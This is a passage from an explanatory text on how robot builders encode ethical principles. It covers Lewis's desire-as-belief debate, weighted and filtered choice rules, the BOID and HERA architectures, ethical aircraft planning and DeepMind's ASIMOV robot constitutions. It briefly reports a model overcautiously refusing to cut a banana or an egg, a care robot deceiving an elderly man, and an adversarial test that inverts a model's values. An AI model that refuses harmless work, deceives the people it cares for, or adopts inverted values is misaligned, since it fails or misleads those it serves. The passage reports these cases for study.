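The case is harder when the robot could prevent two bumps by causing one. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, describe the corresponding division in ethics. Consequentialists hold that the right act is the one that promotes the good overall, so they could approve of a violent act that reduced violence. Non-consequentialists require the act itself to have the good property, in this case non-violence, at least to some degree. A builder who writes "nobody ought to be bumped into" and gives the robot the job of minimising bumps has taken the consequentialist side, perhaps without noticing.

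Lauria thinks that what people ought to do depends partly on what ought to be. For example, if it ought to be the case that Mary lives in Los Angeles, that helps explain why she ought to move there. For the robot, getting from what ought to be to what it ought to do requires a prediction about which action would bring the state about and a decision about whose job it is. Some philosophers would say that the robot has no desire until then. Lauria mentions that Kevin Mulligan connects desires with what ought to be done, and connects only wishes with what ought to be.

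### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

It would simplify the robot if beliefs about what is good could do the work of desires, because the belief base could then hold everything. Lewis turned this idea into a precise thesis and tried to refute it. The desire-as-belief thesis holds that a rational agent values a proposition A exactly as much as it believes that A is good. With values on a scale from 0 to 1:

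V(A) = C(A is good)

Here V is the agent's value for A and C is its credence. The argument also needs the premise that learning A is true doesn't change how much the agent values A, which Bradley and Stefánsson call Invariance. Williams's version of the proof shows why this is plausible. The value of A is an average over the ways A could come true, weighted by how likely each would be if A were true. Those weights already assume that A is true, so learning A doesn't change them. For example, the value of a seaside holiday averages over sunny and rainy ones, and booking the holiday doesn't make sun more likely.

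Now the two premises combine. Learning A can't change V(A), and V(A) always equals the credence that A is good, so learning A can't change that credence either:

C(A is good, given A) = C(A is good)

This has to hold for every credence function the agent could reach by learning. An agent can satisfy it at one moment and break it the next. Suppose the robot gives a credence of 1/2 to a resident's door being open and 1/2 to an open door being good for that resident, and treats these as independent. A reliable nurse then says, "Either that door is open or it would be good if it were." This rules out one of four equally likely cases, and the robot raises its credence in each of the other three to 1/3. Later the robot sees that the door is open.

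| Is the door open? | Is an open door good? | At first | After the remark | After also seeing the door open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Yes | No | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| No | Yes | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| No | No | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| **Credence that an open door is good** | | **1/2** | **2/3** | **1/2** |

After the remark, the robot's credence that an open door is good is 2/3, so by the desire-as-belief thesis it values an open door at 2/3. When it sees that the door is open, the credence falls to 1/2, so the value must fall too. This violates Invariance. Lewis kept the standard rule for updating credences, which produced these numbers, and rejected the thesis.

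Hájek and Pettit point out that requiring only a rough match between value and credence doesn't help. If the robot had started with a credence of 1% in each statement, its credence that an open door is good would have risen to about 50% after the remark and returned to 1% when it saw the open door.

### Which premise to give up

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, object to the way the remark mixes fact and value. They treat each possible world as a pair of a complete factual state and a complete evaluative state, and calculate the pair's probability by multiplying the probabilities of the two states. Learning a pure fact then never changes a purely evaluative belief, so the thesis and Invariance can both hold. They drop the assumption that A can be correlated with "A is good".

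That assumption is hard to avoid in a care home. If the staff mostly open doors for residents who like company, an open door is evidence that an open door is good. Bradley and List's second answer for such cases is to keep the thesis and give up Invariance. This seems right for the table. Something had to make the remark true, so the remark gave the robot some reason to think an open door would be good. Once the robot sees that the door is open, that alone explains why the remark is true, and the extra confidence should disappear.

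Bradley and Stefánsson reject Invariance altogether. They argue that it contradicts Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which Lewis was using. On the usual interpretation of that theory, the value of a proposition is how welcome the news of its truth would be, and old news has a value of zero. Suppose it is 10 points better for the medicine to arrive than not. At a 50% chance of arrival, news that it will arrive is worth +5 and news that it won't is worth −5. At 90%, the figures are +1 and −9, and once arrival is certain, news that it will arrive is worth 0.

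This reply depends on what the numbers measure. Many programs score outcomes on a fixed scale, so arrival is worth just as much after the robot learns of it. Williams's proof also holds the value of each complete outcome fixed, and Invariance follows from that. Anyone who wants to equate a robot's fixed scores with its credences would need a different reply.

Hájek and Pettit argue that "A is good" can express different propositions as credences change. On some theories, a person who calls something good is reporting their own approval, so the content of the sentence changes with the speaker's state of mind. They make a similar point about "right". If the right option is the one that maximises expected goodness by the agent's own credences, then the content of "the short corridor is the right route" changes for the robot when a camera report raises its estimate of the risk of a bump from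 4% to 14%. Lewis thought this solution too easy. It also seems to imply that two people who disagree about what is good are each describing themselves. Hájek and Pettit answer that people who assume their minds work alike can treat the difference as a sign that one of them has made a mistake. Their proposal suits judgements about routes better than it suits the principle, which a care-home manager presumably doesn't mean as a remark about anyone's approval.

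Campbell's *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* (2017) objects to treating "the door is open" and "an open door is good" as independent statements, as the table does. Campbell argues that if the thesis is true, the credence that A is good must already be conditional on A, so learning A can't change it. Campbell admits that Lewis had an older argument that no proposition's credence can always match a conditional credence in this way, but considers that argument controversial. Huw Price had earlier proposed equating the value of A with the credence that A is good *given A*. For the door, that credence is 1/2 at every stage, so the contradiction never arises.

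Byrne and Hájek, in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997), suggest measuring desire with causal decision theory, which values an action for what it would cause and ignores what it merely indicates. Williams shows that the contradiction returns under several standard formulations of that theory, and would rather question whether every proposition, including the nurse's odd remark, is something a rational agent could learn on its own.

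Lewis did not prove that a rational agent's desires can't match its beliefs about the good, but his opponents haven't shown that these desires and beliefs are the same state. Bradley and Stefánsson interpret the desire-as-belief thesis as requiring only that a rational agent's values and credences agree, which would leave a robot's builder free to store them separately.

### Certainty is not importance

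The simple thesis has another problem, which doesn't depend on learning. Bradley and Stefánsson imagine that two friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard. You are almost certain that saving Ann would be good, and equally so for Bob, and you want to save both about twice as much as you want to save either one. But your credence that saving both is good can't be twice a number close to 1. The thesis could hold only if you were less than 50% confident that saving Ann is good. With six friends in the water, your confidence for each could be no higher than one in six.

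The thesis fails here because it accounts for how sure the agent is that something is good, but not for how good it is. Broome (1991) proposes in *Desire, belief and expectation* that a rational person desires a thing in proportion to its expected goodness, and argues that Humeans and anti-Humeans can both accept this. If something has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points and a 40% chance of being worth nothing, its expected goodness is 6 points.

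The care-home robot also needs to distinguish how probable a principle is from how much it matters. It might be 99% sure that nobody ought to be bumped into and 99% sure that medicine ought to arrive within 5 minutes. If its belief base records only those probabilities, the robot can't determine which principle matters more, or whether bumping into two people is worse than bumping into one, so it can't choose between the principles.

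### Principles as policies

Michael Bratman, whose theory of intention underlies BDI, offers a third possibility. People have general intentions, which Bratman calls policies, as well as particular ones. A driver with a policy of wearing a seat belt doesn't weigh comfort against safety before every journey, because the policy already settles whether to wear it. The driver can still make an exception in an emergency without abandoning the policy.

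A policy is general and lasting, like a principle, and it already concerns what to do. But policies are intentions, so unlike desires, they have to be consistent with one another and with the agent's beliefs. If a robot knows that none of its three options satisfies both "never risk a bump" and "always deliver within 5 minutes", it can't have both as policies.

A workable policy for this robot might be to take the short corridor when the camera shows nobody there, and otherwise to hand the medicine to a nurse. The policy accepts a 0.5% risk of a bump on some trips and a late delivery on others. Both principles help explain the policy, but neither specifies it, because someone had to decide how much risk was acceptable. The policy is therefore better described as a result of the principles than as identical to them. The robot still needs the principles because the policy may not cover a new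 situation, such as a burst pipe flooding the short corridor. It can work out a new policy only if it has kept a record of what the old one was for.

Policies may also help to distinguish desires from reflexes. Lauria and Deonna discuss an imaginary man who is disposed to turn on every radio he encounters, though he sees nothing good in doing so. Many philosophers conclude that he doesn't really desire to turn them on, because desiring something requires seeing some good in it. Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker suggest instead that he lacks wider dispositions, such as a disposition to form long-term plans or policies. A robot that only brakes when something touches its bumper resembles this man. The case for saying that a robot desires to avoid bumps is better if avoiding them also affects which route it plans and when it asks a nurse for help.

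### Turning the sentence into a choice

If someone added "nobody ought to be bumped into" to the belief base of Hermes, the mail robot, Hermes would behave as before, because none of its plans refers to what ought to be. The sentence would have an effect only once the program contained a rule for using it to choose actions, such as "if something ought not to happen, prefer actions that are less likely to cause it."

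A Humean would call this rule a cold desire to do what one ought. An anti-Humean could say that the rule makes the stored sentence a belief about what ought to be. The program and its behaviour are the same under either description.

Where the builder puts the principle matters because a robot revises its beliefs and its goals differently. With a general rule like the one above, every "ought" in the belief base affects what the robot does, including any it picks up later. This is useful when a physiotherapist explains that a resident needs a gentle push during an exercise, but if the robot believes whatever it hears, the trickster in Briggs's story could also tell it that bumping into people is fine. If the principle were a fixed goal, neither the trickster nor the physiotherapist could change it. One compromise is to keep the principle in the belief base and accept changes to "ought" entries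 only from named members of staff.

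## Writing principles into the robot

A care-home manager can tell a new nurse that they ought not to bump into anyone and ought to deliver medicine within 5 minutes, and rely on the nurse's judgement when the two conflict. A robot's builder also has to specify what the robot should do when it can't satisfy both principles. There are at least five ways to do this. The builder can turn each principle into a penalty and add up the penalties, use a principle to rule out some options, or rank one principle strictly above another. The builder can also store principles as obligations, separate from the robot's desires, or write them in English for a language model to read.

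### The same two principles, three different choices

Suppose the builder gives the care-home robot a penalty of 100 points for a bump and 2 points for every minute after the deadline. The short corridor gets the medicine there on time but carries a 4% risk of a bump, so its average penalty is 4 points. The long corridor's average penalty is 3 points, made up of 1 point for its 1% risk of a bump and 2 for arriving a minute late. Going to the nurse makes the medicine ten minutes late, which adds up to 20 points. The robot takes the long corridor because it has the lowest average penalty.

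The robot also takes the long corridor if a filter removes any option with a risk above 2%, because that corridor makes it less late than the other remaining option. If safety has strict priority, the robot compares the risks first and uses lateness only to break a tie, so it goes to the nurse. But if the builder keeps that priority and counts any risk under 5% as good enough, all three options tie on safety. The robot then takes the short corridor, the only option that is on time.

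A camera report changes the risk in the short corridor, and the four rules respond to it differently.

| Rule | No report yet (4% risk) | Camera reports "nobody" (0.5%) | Camera reports "person" (14%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of 100 per bump and 2 per minute late | Long corridor | Short corridor | Long corridor |
| Filter at 2% | Long corridor | Short corridor | Long corridor |
| Strict priority for safety | Nurse | Nurse | Nurse |
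| Priority for safety, with under 5% good enough | Short corridor | Short corridor | Long corridor |

Under strict priority, the camera doesn't change what the robot does. Even a 0.5% risk is more than none, so the robot always goes to the nurse and the medicine is always ten minutes late. Accepting any risk below a threshold solves that problem, but then the robot treats a 4.9% risk as no worse than a 0.1% risk.

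The weights and the filter produce the same choice throughout the table, but they won't always. If the long corridor became busier and its risk rose to 3%, the filter would rule out both corridors and the robot would go to the nurse. With the weights, the robot would take the short corridor, because its penalty would be 4 points and the long corridor's would be 5.

Weights let the robot accept a little more risk to avoid a lot of delay. They also require the builder to decide how much lateness is as bad as a bump, and these weights set it at 50 minutes. A manager might well reject that figure, but the choice of route doesn't depend on it closely. Before the robot has any camera data, it will choose the long corridor for any penalty between about 67 and 1,800 points per bump. How the builder penalizes lateness matters more, since a flat penalty for missing the deadline would rule out the long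 corridor.

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, discuss the e-puck, a small wheeled robot that scored actions this way, using a weighted sum of danger and distance from its goal. The drawback is that a large enough penalty of one kind can outweigh a penalty of any other kind. If the care-home robot had to choose between a bump that was certain to happen, at 100 points, and arriving an hour late, at 120, it would choose the bump, which a filter would never allow.

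Weights are also the usual way to put principles into reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. The builder could subtract 100 from the reward for each bump and 2 for each minute late. A robot that learned perfectly would then choose the long corridor, as before. But unless it practised in a simulation first, it would learn about the penalty for bumps by bumping into people. A builder can prevent this with a filter that blocks forbidden actions during training, but the filter needs its own model of which actions lead to bumps.

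### When every option breaks a principle

A filter can remove every option. If no nurse is on duty and the limit is 0.5%, the robot has no acceptable way to deliver the medicine and will probably stay where it is. Stopping is usually safe for a robot in a corridor, but an aircraft can't always stop.

*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) describes an unmanned aircraft whose brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. An aircraft with people on board is crossing the runway ahead. The unmanned aircraft could turn left and hit runway lights, or turn right and hit a member of the airport staff. A filter that rejected any plan causing damage would reject every plan, and the unmanned aircraft would roll straight on towards the other aircraft, the worst of the three collisions.

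Their program therefore treats principles as concerns that it may violate when it has no better plan. An ethical policy ranks the concerns, with higher numbers for graver violations. The program compares plans by the gravest concern each might violate, and breaks ties by comparing the rest of their violations. Its ordinary plans all follow the Rules of the Air, the code for pilots, so it uses the policy only when it has no ordinary plan left. It then gets new plans from a separate planner, which labels each one with the concerns it might violate.

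| Emergency | Plan | Concerns at risk, with ranks | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes fail | Turn left | Own aircraft (1), runway lights (2) | Chosen |
| | Turn right | Own aircraft (1), people (3) | |
| | Continue | Manned aircraft (4) | |
| Another aircraft approaches head-on | Turn left | Rule to turn right (2) | Chosen first |
| | Return to base | Other aircraft (4) | Chosen second |
| | Emergency landing | 500-foot rule (2), objects on the ground (3), other aircraft (4) | |
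| Fuel runs low | Land on an empty road | 500-foot rule (2), infrastructure (4) | Chosen |
| | Land in a field with power lines | Own aircraft (1), 500-foot rule (2), objects on the ground (3), infrastructure (4) | |
| | Land in a field with people | 500-foot rule (2), people (5) | |

In the head-on case, the aircraft has already turned right, as the rules require, and the other aircraft is still coming towards it. The first aircraft breaks the rule and turns left, but the other matches that turn too, so the first heads back to base.

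Dennis and colleagues tested the head-on case with model checking, which automatically searches every possible run of a program model. They let the other aircraft appear or disappear at any point, so that the plans could fail in any order. They proved that whenever the chosen plan violated a concern, every untried plan violated one at least as grave. Each check covered 54 states and took less than half a minute. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) make the same kind of claim for their later version, which they say provably picks the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs".

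The proof covers the program's choice and assumes the planner's labels are correct. In 2013 the planner was a stand-in with fixed answers for each emergency. If it had left "people" off the label for turning right, the aircraft with no brakes would have turned right, and a proof of this kind would still have succeeded.

The policy also ignores the size of a risk. Suppose the care-home robot ranks a possible bump (2) above lateness (1). It goes to the nurse, which risks only lateness. If no nurse is on duty, both corridors risk a bump, but only the long one also makes the robot late, so it takes the short one. The short corridor has four times the risk of a bump, even though the policy puts safety first. Under strict priority based on the percentages, the robot would have taken the long one.

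### Keeping obligations apart from desires

The care home requires the robot to avoid bumps and deliver on time. The robot may also have aims that nobody else cares much about, such as keeping its battery above half. If all of these go into one list of desires, the program can't distinguish breaking a rule from failing to get something the robot wanted.

In *The BOID Architecture* (2001), Broersen, Dastani and colleagues add obligations to the beliefs, intentions and desires of a BDI program. Each of these four components is a set of if-then rules. The program applies the components in a fixed order, and a rule can't add a conclusion that contradicts an earlier one, so earlier components take priority over later ones.

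There are 24 possible orders, but Broersen and colleagues consider only the six that start with beliefs, because the others can produce wishful thinking. In their example, someone wants a long vacation but can't get time off work. If desires go first, the program concludes that the person has no time off and will take the vacation anyway.

They call an agent social if it puts its obligations before its desires, and selfish if it does the reverse. Suppose an agent intends to go to a conference, and a secretary has already booked an expensive flight. The agent ought not to spend too much, but it wants a good hotel. The social agent applies the obligation first, then runs its belief rules again and concludes that after such a flight it can afford only a cheap hotel. The selfish agent applies its desire first and chooses the good hotel.

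The program runs the belief rules again after each step, so it can work out the consequences of an option before committing to it. Broersen and colleagues borrow an example about Al, who owes one task to Bob and another to Chris and can't do both. Even if the task for Bob is trivial, dropping it gives Al a new duty to tell Bob, and he will look unreliable if he doesn't. A program that compared only the two original tasks would miss this. The full version of BOID therefore works out several complete outcomes and then selects one, though Broersen and colleagues admit that all the selection methods they suggest have drawbacks.

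The care home requires its robot both to avoid bumps and to be punctual, so both rules are obligations, and putting obligations before desires doesn't decide between them. The builder has to rank the two rules within the obligations component, which is strict priority again. If punctuality were only a desire, a social robot would go to the nurse and a selfish one would take the short corridor. Separating obligations from desires is more useful when the robot's battery is low, because a social robot won't skip a delivery just to recharge.

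*From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals*, by Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg, also distinguishes norms from obligations. A norm is a general standard of a group, while an obligation is something one agent owes another, usually with a penalty for breaking it. Norms, obligations and desires can conflict, so the agent needs a way to derive from them a set of goals it can pursue together.

In their example, a software agent has to buy a book and ends up committed to buying three copies, for $40 from Amazon, $35 from an eBay auction and $28 from a broker called El Cheapo. Its owner can spend only $50. Cancelling the Amazon order costs $10, backing out of the eBay purchase harms the owner's public reputation, and backing out of the broker's deal causes only some hassle. Judged by these penalties, the agent's obligations favour paying Amazon. The norm that public commitments come first favours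 eBay. The desire to save money favours the broker, since $28 plus Amazon's cancellation fee is $38.

Ideally, a general rule for combining such rankings would respect any preference that no other ranking contradicts, for example, and wouldn't always follow the same ranking. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can meet a short list of reasonable conditions like these in every case. Dignum and colleagues therefore consider which condition to give up. The agent could always follow one ranking, which would make it "dutiful", "social" or "hedonistic" depending on whether that ranking came from obligations, norms or desires. Or it could put everything on a common scale, as the care-home robot does with its weights. Dignum and colleagues object that fixed weights ignore circumstances, since $10 matters less to someone with a higher income.

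They also suggest choosing whatever at least two of the three sources prefer. This doesn't help with the book, because each source prefers a different seller. It also makes the result depend on how the designers classify each consideration. Suppose the care home has a norm against bumps and the robot owes a resident a delivery within 5 minutes. If the designers also gave the robot a desire for fast deliveries, it would choose the short corridor by two sources to one, because speed is counted twice.

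In the end, the software agent persuades Amazon to waive the fee and discovers that the eBay seller misdescribed the book, so it can cancel both orders. Finding this new option helped more than any rule for ranking the original three would have. The care-home robot might similarly ask someone to keep the short corridor clear for two minutes.

### Judging an action by several principles

An action can be wrong even if a robot wants to do it and is able to. *Models for ethical autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2017) describes a design from the French research project ETHICAA that assesses desire, ability and morality separately. The program works out which actions would satisfy a desire and which are possible, given its beliefs. It then uses moral rules, such as "being generous is good", to identify which actions are good. Finally, it combines these results using a ranked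 list of ethical principles to determine which action is right.

In one example, an agent has hidden a fugitive at home, and a killer comes to the door and asks where the fugitive is. The agent has two moral rules, to prevent murders and not to lie. It can tell the truth, lie or refuse to answer.

| Ethical principle | Tell the truth | Lie | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do anything possible that a moral rule or a desire supports | Passes | Passes | Passes |
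| Avoid anything that a moral rule forbids | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Doctrine of double effect | Passes | Fails | Passes |

The doctrine of double effect allows an action with a bad side effect but forbids using something bad as a means to a good end. Refusing passes all three tests, so the agent refuses. That seems sensible, but if refusing were impossible, the program would tell the killer the truth. The truth passes every test that the lie passes and one more, so reordering the principles wouldn't help. The problem is the moral rules, under which preventing a murder is no more important than not lying.

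In the other example, the order of preferences does matter. An agent called Robin Hood wants to court Marian and steal from the rich, and it has a moral rule in favour of generosity to the poor. Robin first prefers an action that is possible, desired and good, but there is none. It next prefers a good action that it doesn't desire, so it gives money to Paul, the only poor agent. Third, it prefers a desired action with no immoral consequences. If a programmer swapped the second and third preferences, courting Marian and robbing either of two rich agents would all be equally right. Robbery would qualify because no rule in the program forbids stealing from the rich.

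Writing out the moral rules and principles separately lets one agent judge another agent's conduct by the other agent's own rules. It can then distinguish an agent that broke its own rules from one that has different rules.

In *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel also give a robot several ethical principles and a causal model of each choice. The model lists the possible actions and their consequences, what causes what, what the agent intends and how good or bad each consequence is. In one example, a care robot lies to the elderly Mr Smith that it will go to the junkyard unless he exercises. The lie gets him to exercise, and the model scores his false belief as −1 and his health as +5.

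HERA's utilitarian principle permits only the action with the highest total utility, so the robot must lie. Its Pareto principle rules out an action only if some alternative is better in one respect and worse in none. It permits both lying and not lying, because lying is better for Mr Smith's health but gives him a false belief. The principle of double effect forbids the lie because the false belief is the means of making Mr Smith healthy.

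Lindner and colleagues think such disagreements are useful, since the robot can treat them as a sign to hesitate and ask people what they think. But the verdicts are only as good as the definitions behind them. In another case, a boat will sink unless the crew throw the biggest person overboard, which would save the other three. HERA's principle of double effect permits this because it treats an action as the cause of a death only if the person would otherwise have lived. The biggest person would have drowned anyway, so by this definition throwing them overboard doesn't cause their death.

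In HERA, each consequence is either true or false, so being late would count the same however late the care-home robot was. The Pareto principle would therefore forbid the long corridor, which the robot chose using the weights, and permit the short corridor and the nurse.

A version of HERA can also learn how good or bad things are. Lindner and colleagues imagine a robot that doesn't know whether people value cakes or deaths. After it sees someone praise a cake, its confidence that cakes are good rises from 50% to 80%, but its confidence that the utilitarian principle permits baking one stays at 50%, because killing three people might be even better. This second figure rises to 80% only after the robot sees people condemn a death. A builder might reasonably prefer to program in the judgment that deaths are bad rather than leave the robot to learn it.

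### Principles in plain English

In 2009, roboticists explained why they couldn't build the three laws from Isaac Asimov's stories into robots: "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) quote this reply in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* and note that language models have since made it possible to program a robot with rules in English. At Google DeepMind, they placed a "constitution", a list of such rules, at the start of a model's prompt and asked the model whether a given instruction to a robot would violate the rules.

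Most of the rules were generated automatically. Given an ordinary picture of a home or office, one model proposed a dangerous change, such as adding a chainsaw to a table, and an image generator made the new picture. The first model then invented situations to fit the picture, good and bad instructions for each situation, and rules against the bad instructions, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

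Rules like this have exceptions. In another process, designed to find them, a model generated a case in which following the rule would be wrong, amended the rule to cover it and repeated these steps. For example, Asimov's first law might stop a robot surgeon from operating, because surgery injures the patient. An amendment about minimising harm would allow the operation.

Sermanet and colleagues tested the constitutions by building the ASIMOV benchmark from these pictures, science-fiction dilemmas and injury reports from about 100 US hospitals. The score is the percentage of answers that match human judgements about which instructions are undesirable. In an adversarial version, they told the model to swap good and bad but still follow its constitution strictly. The scores below are for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

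| Constitution | Normal | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Two lines about a "good person", amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% |

Sermanet and colleagues report a best score of 84.3%, which is the average of the last row. In normal use, the 128 rules scored only about 4 points higher than no constitution, and the two lines did slightly better than the 128 rules. The comparison with no constitution is rough, because without one the model had to answer the vaguer question of whether an instruction was undesirable. Luck probably explains some of the lead of the best of the 339 constitutions they compared, since the whole benchmark has only 1,140 human labels.

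The long constitution helps most in the adversarial test, because a model with inverted values can easily misread "do what a good person would do" but has little room to misread "do not exit the fenced area". However, the 128 amended rules run to about 298,000 characters, the length of a novel. Staff could read and correct a short constitution, which is one of the main arguments for writing principles in English, but hardly anyone would check one this long. Amending a constitution doesn't always raise its score. Five rounds raised the average score of one set of 32 rules from 68.7% to 80.6%, while ten rounds lowered that of Asimov's laws from 75.1% to 67.7%.

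Such a constitution works as a filter. The model outputs "true" or "false" for whether an instruction violates it, and doesn't rank the instructions that pass. If the care-home robot's constitution contained "nobody ought to be bumped into", the model would have to decide whether a 4% risk violates that rule, which sets no threshold. The builder could add "take no route with a risk above 2%", but that would be the same numerical filter as before, applied by a language model.

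Later tests have concentrated on physical limits. A model can understand the rule "never lift more than 5 kilograms" and still break it by misjudging the weight of a box. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a second version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, which adds more kinds of injury, generated videos, and tasks about what a particular robot body can safely do. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) reports that models perform differently on text than on other kinds of input, and that extra training in reasoning helped them keep to safety constraints. According to *ARC* (2026), every leading model in these tests, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, violated constraints at least 30% of the time when it had to combine images, physics and the limits of a robot's body. Those models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

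A written text can also rank its principles. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports on a draft that Microsoft published in September 2026 for its own models. The draft puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used it in training. The draft expresses a strict priority in English. Under it, a care-home robot would let the medicine be late if it could deliver it on time only by working around a rule.

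### How a badly written principle shows itself

Gaps in a set of principles can make a robot too cautious or too permissive. Sermanet and colleagues let people show objects to a model over a video call and ask whether an instruction was acceptable. The model correctly rejected using a knife on a hand. It also rejected cutting a banana, because its constitution protected fragile items, and cutting an egg, which it classified as a living thing. People notice such refusals quickly and can amend the rule, though some would agree that the egg should not be cut. A missing prohibition is harder to notice. Nobody would notice that Robin Hood's program lacked a rule against robbing the rich until someone changed the order of its preferences.

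Another kind of gap appears when two sets of rules apply at once. Dennis and colleagues give their aircraft a separate ranking of concerns for each phase of flight and assume that it is in only one phase at a time. If two phases overlapped, the aircraft might have to compare a concern found only in one ranking with a concern found only in the other, and the policy would not specify which was more serious.

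A badly set risk limit can look like bad luck. If the care-home robot accepts any risk under 5% and takes the short corridor at 4% each time, it has about a 56% chance of at least one bump in 20 trips. An engineer who investigated any one trip would find that the robot had followed its rule. If the bumps logged over many trips were about as frequent as the robot had estimated, the limit was too high. If they were much more frequent, the limit may be fine and the world model needs correcting. When the limit is too low, nobody gets hurt, but the medicine is late day after day, and staff may blame a slow robot.

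Thresholds also make behaviour change abruptly. With a filter at 2%, the robot takes a different corridor when the estimate rises from 1.9% to 2.1%, though the danger has hardly changed. With weights, the robot also switches routes at some point, but the two routes score almost the same at that point, so it matters less which one the robot takes.

Conflicts between principles can make a robot dither. In Asimov's story "Runaround", which Sermanet and colleagues retell, a robot called Speedy has to fetch fuel from a dangerous pool. It keeps circling the pool because its orders drive it forward while its duty to protect itself drives it back. The care-home robot could do something similar in front of the short corridor. If it sets off each time the camera reports "nobody" and turns back each time it reports "person", it may never deliver the medicine, even though every turn follows from its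 principles and its latest belief.

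## Going from beliefs and desires to action

A robot that keeps turning back from the short corridor has beliefs and principles but no settled plan. In Michael Bratman's theory, people avoid such dithering by forming intentions, which are plans they keep to unless something makes them reconsider. To give a robot intentions, a builder needs a procedure for forming them and a rule for giving them up.

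### Why an agent needs intentions

*BDI Logics* (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig, 2015) illustrates Bratman's theory with a trip to Paris. In autumn, someone wants to go there next spring. While this is only a desire, the person weighs it against other ideas for the spring. Once it becomes an intention, they stop considering other trips and start settling the details of this one, such as which weekend to go and whether to take the train. They give up the intention once they have made the trip, come to believe it is impossible, or abandoned a larger plan that it served.

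Bratman thinks people need such plans partly because they have little time to think when they have to act, and partly because plans let them coordinate with others and with their own later actions. Both reasons apply to the care-home robot. If it has told the nurse that it will deliver the medicine itself, the nurse will do something else, and the resident could go without medicine if the robot then changes its plan without telling the nurse.

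Thinking also takes time. Suppose the robot has to stop for 5 seconds to compare its options. If it does this once and then takes the short corridor, the medicine arrives after 2 minutes and 5 seconds. If it stops after every 10 seconds of driving, it makes 12 comparisons and takes 3 minutes. If it stops after every 2 seconds, it makes 60 comparisons, takes 7 minutes and misses its deadline, even if it finds every time that the short corridor is best.

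Rao and Georgeff give a general version of this argument for surroundings that change about as fast as a program can compute. Under decision theory, an agent should compare its options again whenever something changes, but more changes can happen during the comparison. A conventional program instead runs to the end whatever happens. As a compromise, they have the agent store the result of its last comparison and reconsider it only after a change that might matter. The stored result is the agent's intention. This works only if the agent can recognise such changes almost instantly, and much of the later research is about how to do that.

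A modern computer can compare three routes in far less than 5 seconds. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, accepts that an agent with effectively unlimited computing power for its task doesn't need a separate mechanism for reconsidering its intentions. But many plans are more open-ended than a choice of route. Even ten deliveries with three options each allow more than 200 billion schedules, too many for the robot to check individually whenever someone steps into a corridor.

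Some philosophers, including David Velleman and Michael Ridge, argue that an intention is a combination of beliefs and desires. Cariani thinks a designer can leave this open. An intention plays a different part in the program from a mere desire, which is enough reason to store it separately.

### A filter with an override

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned the theory into a design for a program. In this design, an agent's plans reduce how much thinking it has to do. They give it a definite problem to solve, such as how to get to the resident's room, and they filter out options that don't fit with what it already intends, so it deliberates only about the rest.

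The plans are also partial, because working out every detail in advance would be wasteful when conditions may change. This affects which options the filter removes. If someone plans to spend all their cash at lunch, the filter removes the option of buying a book with cash, but it keeps the option of buying the book if they haven't decided how to pay.

A filter alone would make the agent too rigid, so the design includes an override, which lists conditions for considering an option even though it conflicts with the current plan. The agent deliberates about such an option before deciding whether to adopt it. Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when it reconsiders in this way and bold when it doesn't. They illustrate both with Rosie, an imaginary repair robot that sets out to fix a computer display by replacing its picture tube.

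| What Rosie finds | What Rosie does | Does this pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast off | Reconsiders and turns it up | Yes, it is far cheaper than a new tube |
| The old tube is repairable | Reconsiders and repairs it | No, the small gain doesn't cover the time spent deciding |
| The old tube is repairable but will soon fail again | Reconsiders and replaces it as planned | No, the plan stays the same |
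| There is a spare tube, but it is worse than Rosie's | Doesn't reconsider | Yes |
| The spare is slightly better, and comparing them is easy | Doesn't reconsider | No |
| The spare is slightly better, but comparing them would delay important work | Doesn't reconsider | Yes |

No override can get all six cases right. It would have to trigger reconsideration only when this would lead to a worthwhile change, which requires knowing the result of deliberating in advance. A robot that knew the result could simply adopt the better plan. A designer can only choose which mistakes the robot will make more often. If tubes are expensive, Rosie should reconsider whenever there is an alternative to replacing one, even though this will sometimes waste time.

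### One cycle of a BDI program

A BDI program repeats the same steps many times a second. In the cycle below, the care-home robot is outside the short corridor when a nurse asks it to deliver medicine. The robot uses the earlier weights of 100 penalty points for a bump and 2 for each minute late.

| Step | What the program does | Care-home robot |
|---|---|---|
| Perceive | Reads sensors and messages | Receives the request and a camera report of "nobody" |
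| Update beliefs | Changes the belief base and records each change as an event | Lowers the chance that someone is in the corridor from 20% to 2.7% |
| Generate options | Lists what it could now pursue | Deliver the medicine or recharge the battery |
| Deliberate | Selects what to pursue | Deliver the medicine |
| Choose a plan | Finds plans whose conditions hold and adopts one | Takes the short corridor, at about 0.5 points, over the long one at 3 and the nurse at 20 |
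| Act | Carries out the next action in the plan | Drives forward a short distance |
| Reconsider | Drops intentions that are complete or impossible | Keeps the plan, because the medicine is undelivered and the corridor is open |

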